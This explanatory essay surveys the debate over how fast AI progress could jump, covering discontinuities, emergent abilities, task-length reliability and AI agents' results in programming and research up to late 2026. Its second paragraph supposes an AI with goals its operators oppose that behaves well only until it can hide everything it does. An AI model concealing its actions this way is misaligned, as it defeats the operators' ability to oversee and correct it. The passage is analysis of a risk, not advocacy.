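Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay on 14 September 2021 and then argued with him directly, in dialogues that MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, lists among its "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations". He accepted that every technology has precursors but denied that they need to be useful, because a design can have nineteen of the twenty ideas it needs and still achieve almost nothing. He argued that Fermi's nuclear pile produced hardly any power an hour before it became critical, even though it was almost critical by then. He also said that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower, and that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year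 before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

The missing part can also lie outside the technology. Suppose an AI system has a goal that its operators would oppose. If it can hide 95 percent of what it does, they will probably catch it, so it has a reason to behave well. Once it can hide everything, that reason disappears. Its ability to conceal may have grown smoothly, but its behaviour would change suddenly. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It* argues in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* that extending a steady trend for another year or two often works, but that it is hard to know which height on the graph corresponds to an important change in the world.

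Christiano's argument also depends on investors recognising a valuable technology early. According to Grace, physicists seem to have understood that nuclear weapons were possible only after the weapons were already worth pursuing on a huge scale. The Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. That sudden investment helped create the jump, because nobody had paid for a series of weaker nuclear bombs first. Yudkowsky expected AI to follow a similar course, in which a prototype would produce an exciting result and a company would then spend $100 million scaling it up.

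Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to test their views against new AI systems, with mixed results. In October 2021 Yudkowsky described one finding as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. In early November they discussed EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari games. Yudkowsky thought that its reported performance, if true, contradicted Christiano's view outright, because DeepMind had already put substantial effort into the same area and, on that view, no large gain should have been available there. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary of the debate, reports that Christiano, though he expected gradual progress, gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

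### Chess, Go and the size of the effort

Chess programs have Elo ratings, which predict how well one player will do against another. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76 percent. AI Impacts tracked the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The most noticeable jump, around 2007, equaled four or five years of progress.

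A program gaining a steady 50 points a year would take eight years to go from scoring 24 percent against a human champion to 76 percent. Christiano predicted that AI would pass through the human range this gradually on many tasks.

Go seemed to be different. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how surprising this was. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo had broken the trend in playing strength even though it contained very little new technology and its techniques had developed smoothly from earlier ones. In a later conversation in the same series, Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the jump and asked whether neural networks that evaluate positions, which AlphaGo used, had caused a noticeable jump in chess.

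Christiano attributed the jump in Go to DeepMind putting a large team on a problem on which others had spent little. He therefore wanted to compare playing strength with research spending as well as with time. In a hypothetical case, if a program gains 100 points whenever the effort behind it doubles, and effort normally doubles every two years, a company that arrives with 32 times the usual effort will gain 500 points at once. That gain would normally take ten years, but it is on trend for the amount of effort.

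Nobody in the debate produced such a comparison for AlphaGo, and Christiano admitted that he did not know in much detail what had happened. *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent study of technological jumps, quotes a list of research projects from AI Impacts that calls hardware-adjusted Go ratings a particularly important case to check. Yet Go is not among the 38 trends AI Impacts studied. AI Impacts also left open whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for several games, was a discontinuity. The only AI trends it studied were in chess and image recognition, so its results do not cover language models. In image recognition, AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, was a few years ahead of a very short trend.

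AlphaGo may have jumped ahead of the trend over time only because more effort went into it. That distinction made little difference to anyone watching the world's best Go players, but it matters for forecasting because it suggests looking for problems on which someone could suddenly spend much more. Christiano doubted that advanced AI would be such a problem. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected the figure to reach trillions before a takeoff. Spending on that scale would make a surprise by a small team less likely. Effort could still increase suddenly through automation, if AI systems can do research and a company already owns enough chips to run a great many of them.

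### When a technology can improve itself

AI Impacts considers the base rate of large discontinuities extremely low and has found no convincing reason to expect a higher rate for AI, though it regards the question as open. At one chance in a thousand a year, the chance of a large jump within twenty years is about 2 percent. That is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a measured AI ability will jump a century ahead of its trend in that time.

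Measuring jumps in years of progress can make large ones look small in a field that moves as quickly as AI. Algorithmic efficiency, on the GPT-2 measure, has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a sudden 2,400-fold improvement, as large as the one nuclear weapons brought to explosives, would equal only eight and a half years of progress, and AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity. A low rate of jumps, measured in years, is therefore less reassuring about AI than it would be about bridges.

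Runaway growth driven by feedback need not involve a discontinuity, so changes in the rate of progress are better evidence here. They were fairly common. Grace counted relatively sharp ones in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a discontinuity, though she called this a quick observation that needed checking. Land speed records had been rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year. Soon after the first jet-propelled car they were rising by 164 miles an hour each year, yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of the overall linear trend. Jumps are also not always followed by fast growth. The great pyramids were a jump in the height of structures, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

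One objection to applying this record to AI is that none of these technologies could take over the work of improving itself. AI Impacts replies that positive feedback is common in the world but very rarely runs fast enough, or for long enough, to dominate everything else. This observation is general and unquantified, so a direct measurement of the feedback loop in AI research should count for more. AI Impacts also says that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth could change its mind.

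AI progress could become very fast without a jump, even in Christiano's own picture of smooth progress. He imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again after another six months, and again after three. Yudkowsky thought the period before such growth could be much shorter than Christiano expected. Returning to the example of the nuclear pile, he argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might precede AI that is great at it by a month, or even an hour. The length of that interval depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next, so the history of ships and bridges cannot settle whether it would be hours or years.

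## How abilities can appear suddenly while training improves smoothly

An ability can appear suddenly even when nothing inside an AI system changes suddenly. Consider a task of 100 steps, all of which must succeed. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task about 0.003 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Someone testing only whole tasks would see the system go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding, even though its accuracy on single steps rose modestly.

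Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this calculation in reverse to find how many steps a system can take before its chance of making no errors falls to s. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50 percent chance of no errors, 90 percent accuracy per step allows about 7 steps, 99 percent allows 69, and 99.9 percent allows 693. Going from 8 steps to 16 requires raising per-step accuracy from 91.7 to 95.8 percent. The next doubling takes about two more points, and the one after that about one. Scores on short tasks can therefore seem to level off while the length of task a system can finish keeps doubling.

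### Retries, votes and errors that cause more errors

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that success on one step doesn't depend on success on the others, and that a single mistake ruins the task. These assumptions often fail for real tasks, so the actual success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

Suppose the system that gets 90 percent of steps right can tell when a step has failed, and tries again. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, 99 percent of steps succeed within two attempts, and the chance of finishing the task rises from 0.003 percent to 37 percent. Allowing a third attempt raises it to 90 percent. The retries add only about 11 attempts to the original 100, because most steps succeed the first time. A system could therefore go from almost never finishing the task to usually finishing it by learning to notice its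 mistakes, even if it still makes them as often.

Retrying cannot fix some mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run by an AI agent, a model that uses tools and acts over many steps. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the run. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person, which retrying would not have undone.

A system that cannot tell which steps have failed can sometimes correct errors by voting among repeated answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs that takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. For each move, their system kept asking a language model until one answer led all others by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong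 one, it wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). When p is 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a 36 percent chance of a million correct moves in a row, and a lead of four gives 99 percent.

The team, mostly from the technology company Cognizant, completed the puzzle without an error and found that relatively small models were enough. But they had defined the steps in advance, whereas much of the work in AI research is deciding what the next step should be. Voting also helps only where the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

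Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first word right, but even the best fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, accuracy at the hundredth turn fell further. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. A low score on a long task isn't enough to show this effect, because independent errors can also produce one. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) points out that four independent repairs that each succeed 80 percent of the time will all succeed only 41 percent of the time.

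Researchers disagree about how well the simple formula describes real agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The tasks it completes 80 percent of the time should then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found them to be between a quarter and a sixth as long. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls during a task.

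Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that METR's curves cannot establish that agents become more reliable as they work through a task. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate, high for some tasks and low for others. Nearly all successes on long tasks will then come from tasks with low rates, so the average curve flattens as if agents became more reliable along the way. Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. In METR's data, they gave no clear sign of a falling failure rate for any model, and they suggested a rising rate for five leading models in the older of two data releases. Zhao's test relies on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and the result for the newer release depends on how METR obtained its human times. Whichever explanation is right, a sharp threshold on each task can look gradual in an average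 over many different tasks.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to sudden gains in language models. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper plotted scores from several families of models against the computing power used to train them. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

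Some of the most striking cases involve arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites figures in which a model with 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly 1 percent of the time, one with 13 billion did so 8 percent of the time, and one with 175 billion did so 80 percent of the time. The largest model is about thirteen times the size of the next largest, and the figures include none in between, so they don't show how abruptly the ability appeared.

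*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with a model's size, the chance of getting five in a row right rises much more sharply, for the same reason as in the 100-step task. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which the paper admits is not true, but the resulting curves resembled the published ones.

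"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested in three ways whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. First, the researchers rescored the GPT-3 family's answers on two arithmetic tasks by how many tokens were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, and the jumps became smooth improvements. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing metric. Second, they found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Third, they produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing suitably harsh metrics.

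Wei and colleagues had already warned that requiring an exact match could disguise gradual gains, and they found that models' predictions improved on six tasks while the models' scores were still close to random. But some abilities, including translation from French to English, jumped even on metrics that gave partial credit. Berti and colleagues question whether counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic ability. If the correct sum is 9724, the answer 2724 has one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

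Schaeffer and colleagues' argument matters more for forecasting jumps in ability than for judging their consequences. Researchers can extrapolate from the smooth progress underneath a jump. But an accountant can't use a five-digit sum with one wrong digit, and a program with one fatal bug doesn't run. For such tasks, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters in practice, and it can still rise suddenly.

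### Jumps that survive better metrics

Later work looked for sudden changes that remain when the metric is continuous. Much of it uses the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token and usually falls smoothly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. On MMLU and three other tests, models of every size scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For MMLU and a similar Chinese test, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the change is closer to a bend in the curve than a jump.

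*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a toy task. Larger models learned the task from fewer examples, but models of all sizes learned it at about the same loss. The rule has exceptions. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do. Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Models abruptly began to memorise the biographies once the models were large enough or the biographies made up enough of the mixture, and the change was visible in the loss.

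Chance can also turn a gradual trend into a jump. Training starts from random settings, and laboratories rarely train a large model more than once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of random starts on tasks such as adding numbers longer than any in their training data. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the runs split into two groups, those that had learned the method and those that had not. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. The two groups remained distinct on continuous metrics.

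If a quarter of runs succeed at one size and three quarters at the next, a laboratory that trains one model of each size has a better than even chance of seeing the ability appear all at once. The researchers also took two existing language models, reset their final layers to random values, and then trained all the layers of each model on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With the smaller model and 5 percent MMLU questions, nearly every run scored close to zero. At 10 percent the runs split into two groups, and at higher proportions they all scored at about the level of guessing or above. Much of the difference came from whether a model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format at all. Nobody has repeated the experiment at the scale of the leading systems, where hundreds of training runs would be extremely expensive.

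Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in data covering thousands of models. Individual models could still have learned skills suddenly, because each benchmark combines many skills and the models acquired them at different sizes.

### Sudden gains during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded when it succeeds at a task, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. An all-or-nothing reward can cause a real jump in ability, not just the appearance of one, because it affects what the model learns. A model that completes a 100-step task once in 38,000 attempts almost never receives a reward. Once it succeeds one time in three, nearly every batch of attempts includes successes it can learn from, and each improvement makes the next reward more likely.

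*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how abilities can appear suddenly. Training on shorter problems keeps improving the skills that longer ones need, even after scores on the short problems have reached their maximum. If the next problems are much harder, the model's reward on them stays close to zero for a long time, apart from lucky guesses, and then rises quickly until the model has nearly mastered them.

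*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the same pattern in experiments, with long plateaus followed by abrupt rises in the share of problems a model fully solved. This happened with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters, on artificial programming puzzles and on programs that simulate bouncing balls. In one case, further training made performance collapse. A developer who stopped during the plateau would have concluded that the method did not work.

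### Recent benchmark jumps and a steady index

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 percent, according to a revision of the paper *ARC-AGI-3* by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 percent. On 3 September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent.

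That last figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and is the fair one to compare with other models' scores. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The 37-point difference comes from the software, which shows that changing the software can produce a large jump without further training.

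The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 with a corrected set of 43 as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections may explain part of the rise, but they can hardly explain most of it.

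Such jumps can occur while the Epoch Capabilities Index grows fairly steadily. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the expected score at each value of the index. Scores barely move near the bottom of the curve, rise quickly in the middle and level off near the top. On an earlier set of FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI lists scores of 8 percent for a model with an index of 138.8 and 19 percent for one with an index of 142.0. If a single logistic curve runs through both results, each additional point on the index raises the odds of solving a problem by about 37 percent. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a score of 5 percent would rise to about 90 percent in 14 months.

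The curve is based on only two models and on problems outside Tier 4, but the estimate shows that a rise like the one on Tier 4 doesn't require a sudden acceleration. The rise on ARC-AGI-3, from 0.50 to 62.7 percent in about half a year, is harder to explain this way. If general progress continued at the same pace, the ARC-AGI-3 curve would have to be well over twice as steep as the estimated one. Either it is that steep, or models improved faster on this kind of game than they did in general.

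The index can stay steady because models don't improve sharply on every benchmark at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model's score on a test of automating business tasks rose from 60 to 69 percent, while the presentation of its work got slightly worse. However, the index's steadiness is weak evidence that some underlying ability is growing smoothly, because Epoch AI calculates the index from benchmark scores.

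### When a coding agent becomes worth using

A similar curve applies to usefulness. Suppose a programmer can do a job in 60 minutes, or give it to a coding agent. Checking the agent's work takes 45 minutes, because she has to understand code she did not write, and if it is wrong she does the job herself. She could also accept the work unchecked, but each mistake would then cost her 300 minutes later. These invented figures give the following average times:

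| Agent's success rate | Programmer does the job | Agent, with checking | Agent, without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 min | 63 min | 90 min |
| 80% | 60 min | 57 min | 60 min |
| 90% | 60 min | 51 min | 30 min |
| 95% | 60 min | 48 min | 15 min |
| 99% | 60 min | 46 min | 3 min |

Improvements in the agent save her no time until its success rate passes 75 percent. At 80 percent she saves three minutes. Just above that, it becomes faster to stop checking, and by 95 percent the job takes her a quarter of the time it used to. If the job has 100 steps that must all succeed, per-step reliability only has to rise from about 99.78 to 99.95 percent to take the success rate from 80 to 95 percent. Many programmers described a change like this after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, although the model seemed an incremental advance on earlier ones.

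The success rate an agent needs to be worth using differs from job to job. Automatic tests can lower this threshold by making the agent's work faster to check. In a payment system, a mistake may do far more harm than the loss of five hours' work, so someone will keep checking for longer. Because of these differences, a whole company changes gradually unless many of its jobs have similar thresholds. Agents also take over the easily checked work first, which gives their developers experience and revenue before the harder work becomes possible.

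### What can be predicted in advance

Researchers can predict the training loss of a larger model fairly well from smaller ones. They can also extrapolate a benchmark score once it has started to rise, though not with much precision. A score of zero is much less informative, because a model that fails all 50 problems in a test might be able to solve 5 percent of such problems, or only one in a million. If the FrontierMath curve held that far down, a model that solves one in a million would be about two and a half years behind one that solves 5 percent. More questions and repeated attempts can distinguish the two cases, which is how Schaeffer and colleagues found ability in models that had seemed to have none.

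It is also hard to tell why a model is failing. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training method was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later succeeded at a larger scale without that design change. Developers face the same difficulty during a plateau in reinforcement learning, because the reward looks much the same whether the model will succeed the next day or never.

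Developers can get some warning of a sudden jump in performance on a long task by measuring how well the system does each step, how often it notices its own errors, and how much checking people still do. This works best when someone can list the steps and say how many mistakes can be made before the task fails. Nobody has such a list for a whole AI research project.

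## What AI systems can do in programming and in research

An AI research project has roughly three stages. Researchers choose a question and design an experiment, then write and run the code and fix whatever goes wrong, and finally interpret the results and decide what to try next. By late 2026, AI systems could do much of the work in the second stage, often faster than people. There is less evidence about how well they do the first and third stages, and most of it is unfavourable.

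### Programming tasks with a clear goal

The best-known measure of AI's programming ability is METR's time horizon, usually defined as the length of task that a system completes half the time. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines a task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR calculates the horizon from a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length.

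An agent's 50% success rate on tasks as long as its time horizon is an average, and its chance of success varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

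Horizons have grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Those three figures imply a doubling about every three months, somewhat faster than the four months Anthropic gives for the overall trend. The result depends on which models and years one includes. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, but 131 days since 2023.

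By May 2026 the tasks had become too short. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds some tasks that are more open-ended and some that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

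The full title of METR's update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and one likely reason is the length of the tasks. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive, so METR relies on estimates of how long a person would need for the longest ones. If the estimates were double the true times for every task, Astra's horizon would be 20 hours instead of 40, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the trend too. For example, if tasks that seem ten times as long are only eight times as long, the true doubling time is 4 months instead of 3.6. Even fairly large errors may therefore have little effect on the trend, but the horizon of any one model is much less certain. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, equivalent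 to little more than a month of progress.

A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. METR designs most of them to be self-contained, with clear goals that a program can check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that real work often involves other people, limited resources and serious consequences for mistakes, all of which are rare in METR's tasks. METR has itself published evidence for this objection. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its research notes, includes a March 2026 finding about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests.

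### Programming inside the companies

Code that a company uses has met a higher standard than code that only passes a test. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Both figures measure the share of code rather than the share of work, since an engineer may spend a morning deciding what a ten-line change should do. Anthropic's engineers still set the goals and review the results, with help from an automated Claude reviewer.

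Claude has also become good at debugging. On the most open-ended programming problems that Anthropic's staff gave it, its success rate reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude model judged which sessions succeeded. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

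OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports weaker results. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and just 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Such code probably has to fit into a large, specialised system that the agent knows poorly. Agents that match human programmers on METR's tasks therefore don't necessarily match them on other programming work.

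In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported at the time that over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. In October the success rate on such tasks was 35 percent, so the "intern" was still unreliable at work that lasts a single day.

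OpenAI's researchers still value these agents highly. When the company asked how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent. In a separate question about giving up staff, the median was 40 percent. An agent that fails more than half the time can be worth that much if people can spot a failure within minutes and run several agents at once.

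In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October, and staff told it that research advanced mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions. The two accounts are compatible, because people would still lead about three quarters of the work, and "leading" under supervision is less than full autonomy.

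### Experiments with a score to improve

AI systems are much better at designing experiments when a single score shows whether an experiment worked. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

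The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, tests a similar skill. Volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the contest to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

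METR estimated that each one-percent gain in speed had taken people about 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this estimate on interviews with two leading contributors and on an AI model's estimates, and considered the figure very uncertain. Most of the human time went into ideas that failed. The AI agents started from the record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 for all the human effort in the contest.

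Both tasks have an automatic score, so ease of checking cannot explain why one produced a 52-fold gain and the other a gain of 1.5 percent. Newer models might do better on the speedrun, since METR tested none later than Opus 4.8, but the starting point probably matters more. Anthropic warns that the size of its speed-ups depends heavily on how much the original code can be improved, and the speedrun's volunteers had already found most of the easy gains. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project. He called one low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5 the "coolest one", but thought most of the others only adjusted parameters. A laboratory's main training code probably resembles the speedrun more than Anthropic's test, because skilled people have been improving it for years.

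Agents have also outperformed people on an open research problem, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic used a scale on which zero is how well the weak supervisor performs alone, and 100 percent is how well the strong model performs after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, about ten times the hours that two people work in a normal week, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

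### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to aim for. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and whether developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when the kind of data given to a model for tables has changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for computing. Researchers who wrote the two papers graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

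The agents did all of the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the finished papers. The only technical fault that people had to fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

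Both projects had started well, with hypotheses that resembled the human authors' own early ideas. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. In the persona project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. In the other, the agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

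The agents also used AI reviewers to criticise their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. These reviews may mean that AI systems can recognise weak research before they can produce strong research. If so, developers could use such reviews as a reward in training. However, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

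A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, had most of the same problems. The first agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, but this one spent the full amount in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

The study is small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The agents had no option to report failure, which may have pushed them towards writing papers with negative results. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which they disclose as a possible bias. The study also could not include Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in this kind of research. Even so, the graders' preferences alone are unlikely to explain the lowest scores on the scale, and a different model made similar mistakes.

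METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, relaying an account from MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same staff would consider a human colleague's proposal useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first task comes closer than most to testing whether an AI system can judge what is worth investigating, since people had already chosen the question in the other studies.

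Anthropic has evidence that models are getting better at smaller decisions. It found 129 moments in its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

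The researchers had chosen badly at all of these moments, so Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments where the person's choice had been strong. In those cases, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If both results hold in general, Mythos Preview would make the better choice half the time only if people chose badly in more than two thirds of cases. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is therefore good evidence that models are improving at such decisions, but it doesn't show that they now decide better than researchers do.

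### Benchmark horizons and real tasks

A time horizon of a work week is hard to reconcile with agents that fail more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from this kind of data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that the length of task agents complete 80 percent of the time is about nine minutes for Google's internal work and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's tasks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam also argues that the gap is growing.

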